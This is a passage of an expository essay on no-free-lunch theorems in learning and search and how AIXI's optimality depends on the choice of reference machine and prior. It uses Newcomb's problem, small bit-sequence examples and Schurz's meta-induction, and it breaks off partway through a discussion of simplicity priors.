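# No-free-lunch theorems and the dependence of universal agents' optimality on the reference machine

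## The anti-predictor worry and the formal setting

No-free-lunch theorems in the theory of search and learning show that all procedures have the same average performance under certain weightings of the possible problems, the simplest of which counts every problem equally. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, weights problems unevenly, giving more weight to those that a short computer program can describe. Hutter proved several theorems to the effect that no agent does better. Leike and Hutter (2015) later showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that these theorems establish little, because some hold for every agent and others depend on the reference machine, the universal computer whose program lengths determine which descriptions count as short.

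Both sets of results bear on decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. Decision theorists often argue for a way of choosing by pointing to the money it earns in some test case, but different test cases can favour different ways of choosing. Saying which does better overall therefore requires a list of cases and a weight for each. Newcomb's problem, probably the most disputed test case in the field, illustrates how much the answer depends on the weights.

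### Newcomb's problem and its mirror image

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a clear one holding 1,000 dollars and an opaque one holding either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A very reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and has put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing. Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they bring about. It recommends taking both boxes, because the contents are already settled and, whatever probability the agent assigns to the million being there, the clear box adds 1,000 dollars to the expected payoff. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by what one should expect on learning that one has performed them. It recommends taking only the opaque box, because people who do so nearly always find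 the million. Nozick remarked, in a passage quoted in Scott Aaronson's blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, that people divide almost evenly over the answer, and that many on each side think the other side silly.

One-boxers defend their choice by pointing out that they end up rich. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this a maxim in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*: "Rational agents should WIN." Two-boxers reply that they were doing their best to win and had the bad luck to meet a predictor who favours the irrational.

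Taking that reply seriously leads to the anti-predictor. It has the same boxes and the same skill, but it puts the million in the opaque box only if it has forecast two-boxing, so the two-boxers end up richer. A 2012 blog post, *Poor one-boxers*, describes a milder version, in which taking both boxes brings a sure 10 dollars more on the day and another 1,000 dollars the day after. The two-boxers there unfairly mock the one-boxers for their poverty, since they themselves choose for the 10 dollars and give no thought to the next day's 1,000. If wealth doesn't show who chose well in that community, two-boxers can argue that it doesn't show this with Newcomb's predictor either.

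Suppose that neither being ever errs, and that an agent who meets one of them cannot tell which it is. The payoffs in dollars, with averages under two different weightings, are these:

| | Predictor | Anti-predictor | Average at equal weights | Average with weight 0.6 on the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | 1,000,000 | 0 | 500,000 | 600,000 |
| Two-boxer | 1,000 | 1,001,000 | 501,000 | 401,000 |

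If the predictor has weight p and the anti-predictor has weight 1 − p, the one-boxer averages 1,000,000p dollars and the two-boxer averages 1,000p + 1,001,000(1 − p), or 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p. One-boxing therefore has the higher average only if p is greater than 0.5005. At equal weights the two-boxer leads by 1,000 dollars, the contents of the clear box. If both beings are right only 99 per cent of the time, the threshold rises to about 0.50051. The ranking therefore depends on whether one expects to meet the predictor slightly more than half the time, which the description of the two beings does not settle.

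The anti-predictor is a threat to an evidential decision theorist only if she cannot tell it apart from the predictor. If she knows she is facing the anti-predictor, she will take both boxes, because two-boxing now goes with finding the million. When she can tell them apart, she collects 1,000,000 from the predictor and 1,001,000 from the anti-predictor, about twice what a consistent two-boxer gets from the pair.

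*Functional Decision Theory vs Causal Decision Theory*, a blog post critical of one-boxing theories, closes off this escape by having the inverse predictor forecast what the agent would do in the *standard* problem. Its target is functional decision theory, which treats a choice as the output of a procedure that the predictor can also run, and recommends one-boxing in the standard problem. In the inverse problem, followers of functional decision theory therefore find the opaque box empty, take both boxes and leave with 1,000 dollars, while followers of causal decision theory leave with 1,001,000. Over the two problems together, followers of causal decision theory earn 1,002,000 and followers of functional decision theory earn 1,001,000. Functional decision theory has the higher average payoff only if the standard problem gets a weight above about 0.50025, and the post's argument depends on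 the claim that nobody can justify calling either predictor more likely.

Several commenters there thought the case was a cheat, since the payoff depends on what the agent would do in some other problem. One of them then proposed an inverse of the inverse, in which a being says "this is not Newcomb's Problem" and fills the opaque box for agents who would one-box in the standard problem. Functional decision theory earns 1,001,000 from this being and causal decision theory earns 1,000. Adding this case to the list at equal weight brings the totals to 2,002,000 and 1,003,000, which puts functional decision theory ahead again. One can keep inventing such beings indefinitely.

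### Policies, environments and value

A less arbitrary comparison would start from all possible situations rather than a list that one side of the dispute drew up. General reinforcement learning, the theory of agents that learn by trial and error in unknown environments of any kind, has a vocabulary for this. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) explains it especially clearly.

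An agent interacts with its environment in steps. At each step, the agent takes an action and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The *history* is the record of all actions and percepts so far. In Leike's example, the agent is a robot that acts by moving its motors and sending messages over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward might come from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached some goal.

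A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every history, including histories that will never occur, and in this sense it fully describes behaviour. A decision procedure, such as causal or evidential decision theory, is by contrast a method for choosing acts based on beliefs and goals. It yields a policy only when combined with particular beliefs.

An *environment* is a rule that gives the probability of the next percept (an observation and a reward), given the history and the latest action. Like a policy, it is complete, meaning that it gives these probabilities for whatever the agent might do. The only structural condition is that a percept may not depend on the agent's future actions. Leike and Hutter also let the probabilities of the possible next percepts sum to less than one. The missing probability can be interpreted as the chance that the environment stops or the agent dies, but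 they treat it as a technical convenience and attach no importance to this interpretation.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Sums of money fit this range after a change of unit. If $1,001,000 counts as 1, then $1,000,000 is about 0.999 and $1,000 is about 0.001. Since an agent may run forever, its rewards could add up to infinity. To prevent this, the theory applies a *discount function*, a sequence of non-negative numbers γ₁, γ₂, γ₃ and so on with a finite sum, where γₖ is the weight given to the reward at step k. Under geometric discounting with a rate of 0.9, the weights are 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, and the steps after the 44th have less than one per cent of the total weight. Setting every γ after some step m to zero gives the agent a finite lifetime, since rewards after step m don't count.

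The *value* of a policy π in an environment ν is then

V(π, ν) = E[γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + γ₃r₃ + …] / (γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₃ + …)

where r₁, r₂, r₃ are the rewards and E stands for the expected amount, the average over everything that might happen when π acts in ν. In words: multiply each reward by how much its step counts, add up, take the average over chance, and divide by the largest total that anyone could have had. The division keeps every value between 0 and 1. An environment that pays 1 at every step gives all policies the value 1, and an environment that pays 0 for ever gives them all the value 0; Leike and Hutter call these heaven and hell. With the geometric rate of 0.9, a policy that gets nothing at the first step and full reward ever after has the value 0.9. The same calculation, started from a later step, gives the value of a policy after any given history.

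When the environment is known, the best policy is the one with the highest value in it. Under the assumptions so far, such a policy always exists if there are finitely many possible actions and percepts. When the environment is unknown, Leike states the general problem as choosing a policy that maximises expected reward in any environment of a given class. He notes that this statement is deliberately vague, because it leaves open how to balance more reward in some environments against less in others. The same trade-off separates the predictor from the anti-predictor, except that the class may contain infinitely many environments instead of two.

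### Programs and their lengths

Hutter proposes to fill the gap using a measure of simplicity from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine with an endless tape, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules for what to do next. As far as anyone has found, *Turing machines* can carry out every procedure that a person could carry out by following fixed instructions. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, an introduction for non-specialists, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) compare a Turing machine to an ordinary computer whose memory can be extended whenever needed.

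A *universal machine* is a Turing machine that can simulate every other Turing machine. It reads a description of another machine, called the *program*, together with that machine's input, and produces the output that the other machine would have produced. An everyday computer runs installed programs in much the same way. There are infinitely many universal machines because there are infinitely many ways to encode descriptions of machines. Each encoding makes some programs shorter and others longer.

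With a universal machine U in hand, one can say how simple a thing is by asking how short a program can be and still print it. This is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here |p| is the length of the program p in bits, and the formula gives the length of the shortest program that makes U print x and stop. Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate it with two thousand-digit numbers. The first is a thousand 9s in a row, which a one-line loop can print. The second is random, and no program that prints it is appreciably shorter than one that contains all thousand digits. The phrase "a random thousand-digit number" is short, but it does not count as a description of the second number because it fits a vast number of others equally well.

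The Kolmogorov complexity K depends on the universal machine U, but switching machines changes the complexity of any string by at most a fixed number of bits. This number, the compiler constant, is the length of a program that lets one machine run the other's programs.

### Universal priors, universal mixtures and AIXI

The same measure applies to environments. The class that Hutter uses contains the (lower semi-)computable ones. An environment belongs to it if some program can produce, for any actions and percepts, a rising series of estimates that approaches their probability from below, even if nobody can tell at a given moment how close the latest estimate has come. One can list all such environments by listing the Turing machines that generate them. The complexity K(ν) of an environment is then the complexity of its number on the list, and its weight is

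w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

so that each additional bit of complexity halves the weight. An environment of 10 bits has the weight 1/1,024, and one of 20 bits a little less than one in a million. The weights of all the environments together come to at most 1, because the theory only admits programs of which none is the beginning of another. Rathmanner and Hutter see in this formula a reconciliation of two old maxims, Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the observations and Occam's advice to prefer the simplest.

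Leike and Hutter define a *universal prior* as any assignment of a positive weight to every environment in the class, with the weights summing to at most 1. The definition does not require simpler environments to get more weight. The formula 2^(−K(ν)) gives one universal prior for each choice of universal machine, but there are other universal priors that do not come from this formula for any machine.

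A prior over environments defines one further environment, the *universal mixture* ξ:

ξ(e | a) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e | a)

The sum runs over all environments ν in the class, where e is a series of percepts and a is a series of actions. The probability that the mixture assigns to e given a is the weighted average of the probabilities that the individual environments assign to it. Another way to construct a universal mixture is to feed a universal machine coin flips in place of a program. A particular three-bit program then comes up with probability 1/8 and a particular ten-bit program with probability 1/1,024. The probability that the machine outputs e in response to a is the sum of these probabilities over all programs that would do so. Leike and Hutter treat the two constructions as equivalent, though the probabilities they give need not be equal.

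The payoff table above described a mixture of two environments with weights p and 1 − p. Its averages were values in the mixture, because before any percept arrives, the value of a policy in ξ is the weighted average of its values in the separate environments. As percepts arrive, the weights shift by Bayes's rule. If two environments each start with weight one half, and the first percept had probability 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other, their weights after that percept are 0.9 and 0.1. The mixture's probability for the next percept given the earlier ones already includes this update.

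*AIXI* is the policy that has the highest value in the universal mixture:

AIXI = the π that maximises V(π, ξ), after every history

AIXI chooses an action by working through the future as a branching tree, averaging over percepts according to ξ where the environment moves and taking the best branch where the agent moves. If two actions tie, either will do. AIXI therefore takes less likely environments into account, and an improbable one in which an action would be disastrous can outweigh a probable one in which the same action would be mildly useful. No program computes AIXI exactly, and Hutter was interested in it as a standard for judging agents that can be built.

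AIXI is *Bayes-optimal* by construction, meaning that it has the highest expected reward under a particular prior. The question is how much this optimality matters when someone has to choose the prior.

### Remixing a universal mixture

A short lemma in Leike and Hutter's paper shows how loose the word "universal" is, and their harder results rest on it. Take any universal mixture ξ whose prior w is itself lower semicomputable, as 2^(−K(ν)) is. Take any environment ρ in the class, however odd. Choose two fractions q and q′, with q greater than zero and the two adding up to at most 1. Then

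ξ′ = qξ + q′ρ

is again a universal mixture, and is again an environment in the class. In words: shrink all the old weights by the same factor, and give some or all of the weight that this frees to an environment of your choice.

The new prior is universal because its weights are all positive and sum to at most 1, which is all the definition requires. It gives each environment ν the weight q · w(ν), and gives ρ an extra q′. Since q and every w(ν) are positive, every new weight is positive. The old weights sum to at most 1, so the new ones sum to at most q + q′ ≤ 1.

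q′ can be arbitrarily close to 1. Suppose the shortest description of an environment ρ is 100 bits long, so the simplicity formula gives it a weight below one in 10³⁰. Setting q = 0.001 and q′ = 0.999 gives ρ more than 99.9 per cent of the weight in the new mixture, which is just as universal as the original.

The lemma applies directly to the two boxes if we treat each being as an environment that pays according to the agent's action. Suppose the agent's lifetime is a single step and 1,001,000 dollars counts as a reward of 1. The first mixture gives weight 0.9 to the predictor and 0.1 to ξ. With the predictor, one-boxing earns about 0.998 more than two-boxing, which adds about 0.898 to its expected lead. The ξ term can reduce that lead by at most 0.1, so one-boxing leads by at least 0.798. The second mixture replaces the predictor with the anti-predictor. Two-boxing then earns 1 more than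 one-boxing in that environment and leads overall by at least 0.8. Both mixtures are universal, and AIXI takes one box under the first and two under the second.

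## No-free-lunch theorems

One way to avoid favouring either the predictor or the anti-predictor is to give every possible problem the same weight. In the 1990s David Wolpert proved that, under this weighting, all methods of learning from examples perform equally well on average, and he and William Macready proved the same for search methods.

### Eight sequences of three bits

Suppose someone sees the first two bits of a three-bit sequence and has to guess the third. One rule guesses that the third bit will match the second, and another guesses that it will differ.

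| Sequence | Repetition rule's guess | Reversal rule's guess | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 1 | Repetition |
| 001 | 0 | 1 | Reversal |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | Reversal |
| 011 | 1 | 0 | Repetition |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | Repetition |
| 101 | 0 | 1 | Reversal |
| 110 | 1 | 0 | Reversal |
| 111 | 1 | 0 | Repetition |

Every rule is right in four of the eight cases. The eight sequences form four pairs whose members differ only in the third bit, such as 010 and 011. A rule guesses the third bit from the first two, so it makes the same guess for both members of a pair and is right for exactly one.

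Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, extend the example to guesses about all three bits. Someone eats oatmeal every morning and guesses beforehand, from the earlier mornings alone, whether it will be tasty. Over three days there are seven possible pasts (counting the empty one), and therefore 2⁷ = 128 possible rules for guessing. Each rule makes no mistakes in one of the eight possible histories, one mistake in three, two in three and three in one. This is because a rule and a list of which guesses were right and wrong together determine the history. If the rule's first guess is "tasty" and the list marks it as right, the first bowl was tasty, which settles the rule's second guess, and so on. For any rule, each of the eight possible lists thus corresponds to exactly one history. So the rules have the same spread of scores as well as the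 same average.

The tie depends on the weights. If 000 and 111 have weight 0.2 each and the other six sequences 0.1 each, the repetition rule is right with probability 0.6 and the reversal rule with probability 0.4. Exchanging the weights within each pair gives 001 and 110 weight 0.2 each, and the reversal rule is then right with probability 0.6. The same exchange turns any weighting that favours one rule into one that favours the other by the same margin.

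### Learning from examples

Wolpert's theorem concerns supervised learning, in which an algorithm receives a training set of inputs with their correct outputs and guesses the outputs for other inputs. The unknown function from inputs to outputs is the *target*. In Sterkenburg and Grünwald's version, the inputs are bowls of oatmeal, and the algorithm guesses whether each is tasty. The bowls differ in temperature, colour and smell, each with two possible values, so there are eight kinds of bowl and 2⁸ = 256 possible targets. Once the algorithm has learned whether six of the kinds are tasty, four targets remain, one for each way of labelling the other two. Whatever the algorithm guesses about those two kinds, both guesses are right for one of the remaining targets, one guess is right for two of them, and neither is right for the last, so the average error is one half. The average error is the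 same for every training set that omits at least one kind of bowl, and therefore also on average over those training sets.

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved the general result. For any finite sets of inputs and outputs, the sum

Σ P(C | f, m)

taken over all targets f, is the same for every learning algorithm. Here m is the size of the training set and C is the error on inputs outside it. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, also gives a Bayesian form: if all targets have the same prior probability, then the probability of any given error, once the data are in, is the same for every algorithm.

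The theorem counts only errors on inputs outside the training set, because otherwise an algorithm that remembers its data would beat one that forgets them. It also assumes that the data carry no information about the target's values at inputs outside the training set, and that the way of scoring errors is "homogeneous", which means that every guess has the same collection of losses across the possible outputs. Scoring guesses as right or wrong meets this condition, but scoring them by their distance from the truth generally doesn't. If the possible outputs are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, for example, a guess of 0.5 is off by 1.2 in total, while a guess of 0.9 is off by 2.0. Always guessing 0.5 is therefore better on average than always guessing 0.9, although neither rule uses the data.

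Wolpert's best-known example is cross-validation, a standard way of choosing among learning algorithms. It tests each algorithm on held-back data and picks the one with the smallest error. "Anti-cross-validation" picks the one with the largest error. By the theorem, the two have the same average error over all targets. Wolpert's 2021 paper illustrates this with two simple algorithms for binary outputs. The majority algorithm predicts the output that was more common in the training set, and the anti-majority algorithm predicts the less common one. If the target gives the same output everywhere, anti-cross-validation selects the anti-majority algorithm and is wrong every time. Since its average error over all targets is one half, it must do better than chance on some of the others. Cross-validation does worse than chance on those targets, because the two algorithms always make opposite predictions.

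### Search

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, study how to find a good point in a finite set when the only way to learn a point's value is to visit it. A problem is a function f that assigns each point a value from a finite set. A search algorithm is a rule that chooses a new point based on the points visited so far and their values.

The eight sequences can also serve as search problems if we read each one as a function on three points. For example, 011 is the function whose value is 0 at the first point and 1 at the second and third. Suppose an algorithm can look at two points to search for a 1. Whichever point it looks at first, the value there is 1 in four of the eight functions. Its second choice may depend on the first value, but half of the functions that still fit have a 1 at the new point. Each of the four possible records (00, 01, 10 and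 11) therefore comes from exactly two functions, so every algorithm finds a 1 in six of the eight functions.

The same counting works for larger sets. With |X| points and |Y| values, each record of m values comes from |Y|^(|X|−m) functions, whatever the algorithm. Any measure of performance that depends only on the record therefore has the same average over all functions for every algorithm. On average, a method that climbs towards higher values is no better at finding the highest one than a method that descends. Wolpert and Macready extend the result to algorithms that choose points at random, and they prove a similar theorem for some kinds of function that change during the search.

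The theorem does not cover computing time, or methods such as branch and bound that use knowledge of how the function is built. Wolpert and Macready also count only evaluations of new points, because an algorithm that looked at the same point twice would find a 1 in only four of the eight functions. A similar condition is essential when the theorem is extended to agents.

### Weightings that produce the tie

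The search theorem does not require equal weights on all functions. In 2001 Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved a sharper version, which *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) states formally. When every function in a class has the same weight, all search algorithms perform equally well on average over the class if and only if it is *closed under permutation*, meaning that shuffling the inputs of any function in the class gives a function that is also in the class.

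The functions 001, 010 and 100 form such a class because shuffling the points only moves the 1, so no search order is better than another. The non-decreasing functions 000, 001, 011 and 111 do not, because shuffling 001 can give 100, which is not among them. An algorithm that can check only one point finds a 1 in three of these four functions if it checks the third point, but in only one if it checks the first.

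Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, extended the result to unequal weights. All search algorithms perform equally well on average if and only if functions that arrange the same values in different orders have the same weight. For binary functions on three points, 001, 010 and 100 must have equal weights, as must 011, 101 and 110, while 000 and 111 may have any weights. According to *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019), several other researchers proved this independently. Weighting functions by simplicity generally violates the condition, because some arrangements of the same values have shorter descriptions than others.

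The weighting used earlier, with 0.2 each on 000 and 111 and 0.1 on the rest, meets this condition, so all search algorithms tie under it, although the repetition rule beats the reversal rule by 0.6 to 0.4. Finding a 0 at the first point makes a 0 more likely at the second and third points by the same amount, which helps in predicting the next value but not in choosing where to look. For all prediction rules to tie, the third bit must be 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the first two were. Results about search therefore don't automatically transfer to prediction, or to agents that do both.

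Igel and Toussaint (2001), in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, proved that only a negligible share of all function classes meet the permutation condition. For three points and two values, 15 of the 255 non-empty classes do. For four points, 31 of 65,535 do. This count is weak evidence about how often real problems meet the condition, because it gives every class the same weight, and the dispute is over whether equal weights mean anything. Igel and Toussaint's argument that classes of practical interest are unlikely to be closed under permutation is more relevant. In many practical problems, neighbouring points have similar values, and most ways of shuffling the points destroy that similarity.

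*The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search* (Montañez, Hayase et al., 2019) gives a version that doesn't require permutation closure. It defines an algorithm's bias towards a set of points as its chance of hitting the set on a query, minus the chance for a random pick. For any algorithm, the biases towards all sets of a given size add up to zero. For example, suppose an algorithm picks one of ten boxes, one of which holds a prize. Its probabilities for the ten boxes add up to 1, so its chance of finding the prize, averaged equally over the ten possible locations, is a tenth. This version still uses equal weights, but applies them to the prize's possible locations. The proof also holds the algorithm's information fixed while the prize moves, so the information can't reveal where the prize is in general.

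### Play against an adversary

The theorem can also be stated without weights, with an adversary instead of a prior supplying the answers. She doesn't have to choose a function beforehand, since each query goes to a new point and any answer is consistent with some function. She can therefore give any searcher the worst value every time. In the three-bit example, she waits for the guess and then makes the third bit the opposite. Every rule that makes a definite guess fails, while a guesser who tosses a coin is right half the time, provided that she can't see the coin. According to a note in The Bactra Review's *Truth from Trash*, which cites a 1998 paper by Joseph Culberson, this formulation is equivalent to the usual one, if not stronger.

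If the adversary tosses a fair coin for each answer, every function is equally likely and the ordinary theorem follows. If she chooses answers to defeat the method, the result describes the worst case and holds for any method, whatever the weights. But the worst case for one method can be easy for another. To defeat the repetition rule, an adversary must always reverse the second bit, so the reversal rule scores perfectly against her. Similarly, the anti-predictor defeats one-boxers, but two-boxers do well against it.

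### Agents that act

Bill Hibbard extended the result to agents that act and receive rewards, in order to examine a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed. Their measure averages an agent's reward over computable environments. *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) replaces these environments with finite-state machines. Each machine has n states and a table that gives, for each state and action, the next state, an observation and a reward from a finite list. The agent sees the observations and rewards but not the states. All machines with the same number of states have equal weight, and an agent's score is its expected discounted reward over a limited number of steps, averaged over the machines.

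Hibbard adds the No Repeating State Condition, under which a machine may never return to a state it has left. Such a machine must eventually end, but it may not do so before the last step that counts towards the score. His Proposition 2 is that, under these conditions, every agent has the same score, the plain average of the possible rewards. If these are 0, 0.5 and 1, every agent scores 0.5.

The proof swaps rewards between machines:

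1. Fix an agent, a state s and an action a. Sort the machines by the reward in their table for taking a in s.
2. Pair each machine that pays one reward there, say 0, with the machine that pays another, say 1, and is otherwise identical. Changing a reward doesn't change which states follow which, so if one machine never repeats a state, neither does its partner.
3. The agent's interaction with the two machines is the same until it takes a in s. Since s cannot come round again, the agent's probability of being in s and taking a at any given step is the same for both.
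4. Every reward is therefore equally common, over all machines, at that state, action and step. Adding up over states and actions shows that the agent's expected reward at each step is the average of the possible rewards.
5. The discount weights add up to 1, so the total over all steps is the same average, and averaging over machines of different sizes doesn't change it.

A small example shows the condition's effect. There are two actions, left and right, and the rewards are 0 and 1. The first agent starts with left, repeats it if the reward was 1 and otherwise switches. The second agent also starts with left, but switches if the reward was 1 and otherwise repeats it. Suppose that after one step the machine always moves to a second state with its own rewards. The four rewards can be set in 16 ways, giving 16 machines. At the second step each agent receives a reward it has not seen before,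 which is 1 in half of the machines whatever the first reward was, so both agents average one half on that step.

Now let the machine stay in its first state, which the condition forbids. Only four ways of filling in the rewards remain:

| Reward for left, right | First agent's second reward | Second agent's second reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
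| Average | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The weights are still equal, but the first agent does better because the first reward is now evidence about the second. Step 3 of the proof fails here because changing the reward for going left changes what the agent does when it returns to the same state. The condition serves the same purpose as Wolpert and Macready's rule that only visits to new points count.

Hibbard admits that the condition looks artificial, but argues that it holds in the physical universe, because by the second law of thermodynamics some irreversible process is always under way and the universe never returns exactly to an earlier state. He says people still learn by recognising situations similar to earlier ones. When all machines have equal weight, such similarity doesn't help, because a machine's table for one state gives no information about its table for another. He concludes that a useful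 measure of intelligence has to weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past. He also shows that the Legg–Hutter measure needs a restriction on the reference machine, since some machines let a single environment dominate the score.

With equal weights on only the predictor and the anti-predictor, the two-boxer earns slightly more on average. Suppose instead that each act could earn any of the four amounts that the two beings pay (0, 1,000, 1,000,000 or 1,001,000 dollars), regardless of what the other act would earn. This gives 16 one-step environments, which include both beings and the versions of them with the two acts' rewards swapped. With equal weights on all 16, each act averages 500,500 dollars.

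### The dispute over equal weights

The most common objection to the theorems is that equal weighting assumes the conclusion, since all learning methods will perform equally well if there is nothing to learn. Someone who gives equal weight to all binary sequences must still consider 0 and 1 equally likely after seeing a million zeros. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite Rao and colleagues, who in 1995 described equal weighting as the definition of a random universe in which learning is impossible. They also trace the point back to George Boole, who noted in 1854 that if every ball in a bag is equally likely to be black or white, past draws should not change what one expects from the next.

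Wolpert replies that the theorems don't depend on anyone believing the even weighting. For any two algorithms there are, loosely speaking, as many priors under which the first does better as priors under which the second does. In the 1996 paper he therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who prefers an algorithm to show that the true prior favours it. Wolpert and Macready say much the same of search. One has to know which structure a class of problems has and choose the algorithm to suit it. Knowing only that the class has some structure isn't enough, because that structure might suit a different algorithm.

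Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that counting priors doesn't remove the difficulty, since one can also ask why every prior should count equally. An algorithm's expected error under a prior is a weighted sum of its errors on the targets, so averaging it evenly over all priors gives the same result as using the average prior, which is uniform. The theorem about priors therefore can't give independent support to the theorem about targets. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also think that critics concede too much when they try to show that the world is regular, because Wolpert is the one claiming that all algorithms are equivalent and should have to justify the weighting behind that claim.

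In his 2021 paper, Wolpert denies that he considers the even weighting privileged in any way, and calls the theorems a mathematical tool for examining what follows without assumptions. On this reading they are hard to fault. Pointing out that the real world is not uniformly random does not favour any algorithm until someone specifies how it departs from randomness, as the mirror-image weightings of the three-bit sequences show. But lacking a justified preference among algorithms does not prove that they are equally good. If no weighting has been justified, then neither the even weighting nor the tie it produces has been justified.

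Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker statement that needs no weights. For every rule that draws conclusions from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other rule does well. In the three-bit case, the repetition rule fails on 001 and the reversal rule succeeds. This rules out a universal method but allows some methods to be better than others. They mention Gordon Belot's results on predicting infinite sequences, which show that for every computable method, another succeeds in all the same cases and more, so no computable method is best. They propose judging standard learning algorithms relative to a *model*, a set of hypotheses that the user supplies for the problem. An algorithm can then be good relative to any model it receives, and the user is responsible for choosing a model that fits.

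### Schurz's meta-induction

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz thinks at least one method needs no prior. In his 2019 book *Hume's Problem Solved*, he defends *meta-induction*, which predicts by following other predictors according to their success so far. The title refers to David Hume's argument that the past success of induction (expecting the future to resemble the past) can't justify relying on it, because inferring future success from past success is itself induction.

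The simplest version copies whichever predictor has the best record, and it can fail badly. Suppose one predictor always says 1, another always says 0, and each new bit proves the current leader wrong. The copier is then wrong every time, although one of the two predictors must be right at least half the time. Schurz therefore recommends a weighted average of the predictions. In one variant, a predictor's weight is proportional to how far its score exceeds the meta-inductivist's, and predictors who have done worse than the meta-inductivist get no weight. If errors are scored in a suitable way, such as by distance from the truth, this method's long-run average success is at least as high as that of the best predictor it can follow. The guarantee holds for every sequence, with no assumption about which are likely. In the short run the method can fall behind the best predictor, but only by a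 limited margin that shrinks towards zero.

Schurz builds a justification of induction on this guarantee in two steps. First, meta-induction is worth using in any possible world, because in the long run it can't do worse than any method it can follow. Second, inductive methods have done better than others so far, so meta-induction now favours them. He claims the argument avoids Hume's circle because its first step doesn't rest on past experience.

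This seems to contradict Wolpert's theorems. Some methods never do better than meta-induction in the long run and sometimes do worse, yet their average performance over all sequences is the same as meta-induction's. Wolpert resolves the conflict by pointing out that the no-free-lunch theorems average each method's performance separately, whereas Schurz's guarantee compares two methods sequence by sequence, "head to head". One method can lose heavily to another on a few sequences, beat it narrowly on many, and still have the same average performance. Wolpert accepts that such asymmetries exist, but he argues that under the usual form of Bayesian decision theory they give no reason to prefer one method, since only expected performance counts.

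Wolpert also disputes the wider claim that meta-induction succeeds whenever any method does. He argues that for every meta-inductive method there is a prior under which it does worse than random guessing and its opposite does better, as with cross-validation and anti-cross-validation. This is compatible with Schurz's guarantee, which only covers success relative to the methods that the meta-inductivist can follow, and so allows meta-induction to do poorly when all of those methods do. A meta-inductivist who could follow the opposite method would catch up with it in the long run.

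Schurz attributes the tie to the even weighting, which gives total probability zero to the infinite sequences on which meta-induction beats an inferior method, so they can't affect the average. Among finite sequences, those dominated by one bit become rarer as length grows. About 4 per cent of binary sequences of length 20 have the same bit in at least 15 places, but fewer than one in a million of length 100 have the same bit in at least 75. Schurz takes the zero probability as a reason to reject the even weighting. He says a reasonable prior should give some positive weight, however small, to worlds in which the better methods can do better.

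He also considers a prior that spreads its weight evenly over the possible frequencies of 1s rather than over the sequences. Under this prior, a long run of zeros makes another zero very likely, so induction does well. Wolpert objects that statistical physics relies on weighting patterns evenly, not frequencies, and that thousands of experiments support this. The objection counts against the frequency prior as a general description of the physical world. It does less to weaken the guarantee for meta-induction, which doesn't use that prior, and Schurz himself says there is no objective answer to which prior is right.

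For short sequences, Schurz's case rests on simulations of all binary games of 20 rounds, weighted equally. When predictions were scored by their distance from the truth, every method averaged exactly 10 points out of 20, as the theorem requires, but the spread differed. Meta-induction rarely fell far below 10 and did well on regular sequences, while predicting the majority of earlier bits sometimes scored very poorly. When the scoring punished large errors more heavily, a variant of meta-induction had a higher average than the other methods that tried to learn, but a method that always predicted one half, and so never learned, had the highest average.

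The guarantee is harder to apply to agents whose actions affect what happens next. The meta-inductivist has to know how each method would have scored on the same events. A weather forecaster can work this out, because the weather doesn't depend on the forecast. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty sees what two-boxing earned, but not what the predictor would have put in that box for a one-boxer.

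## Simplicity priors and what they restore

All prediction rules tie when the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever came before it. A prior that favours short programs makes some next bits more likely than others. Suppose someone has seen a thousand zeros. One program prints zeros for ever, and another prints a thousand zeros and then ones. The second has to contain the number 1,000 and an instruction to switch. If that takes ten extra bits, 2^(−K) gives it 1/1,024 of the first program's weight. A predictor who considers only these two programs will therefore think another zero 1,024 times as likely as a one.

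The same prior favours the reversal rule after 010101…, because "alternate" is also a short instruction. It favours regular sequences over irregular ones without singling out one kind of regularity. Several results show the size of this advantage, which differs between classifying, searching and predicting.

### Classification

Lattimore and Hutter (2011) return to Wolpert's setting in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. The inputs are all strings of n bits, each labeled 0 or 1. A learning algorithm sees the labels of all but k inputs and guesses the rest. Its average error is one half when all possible labelings have equal weight.

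Lattimore and Hutter replace the equal weights with a prior that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, which applies the coin-flip construction of the universal mixture to strings of labels. They prove that for any fixed k, once n is large enough, some algorithm has an average error below one half. The proof constructs one:

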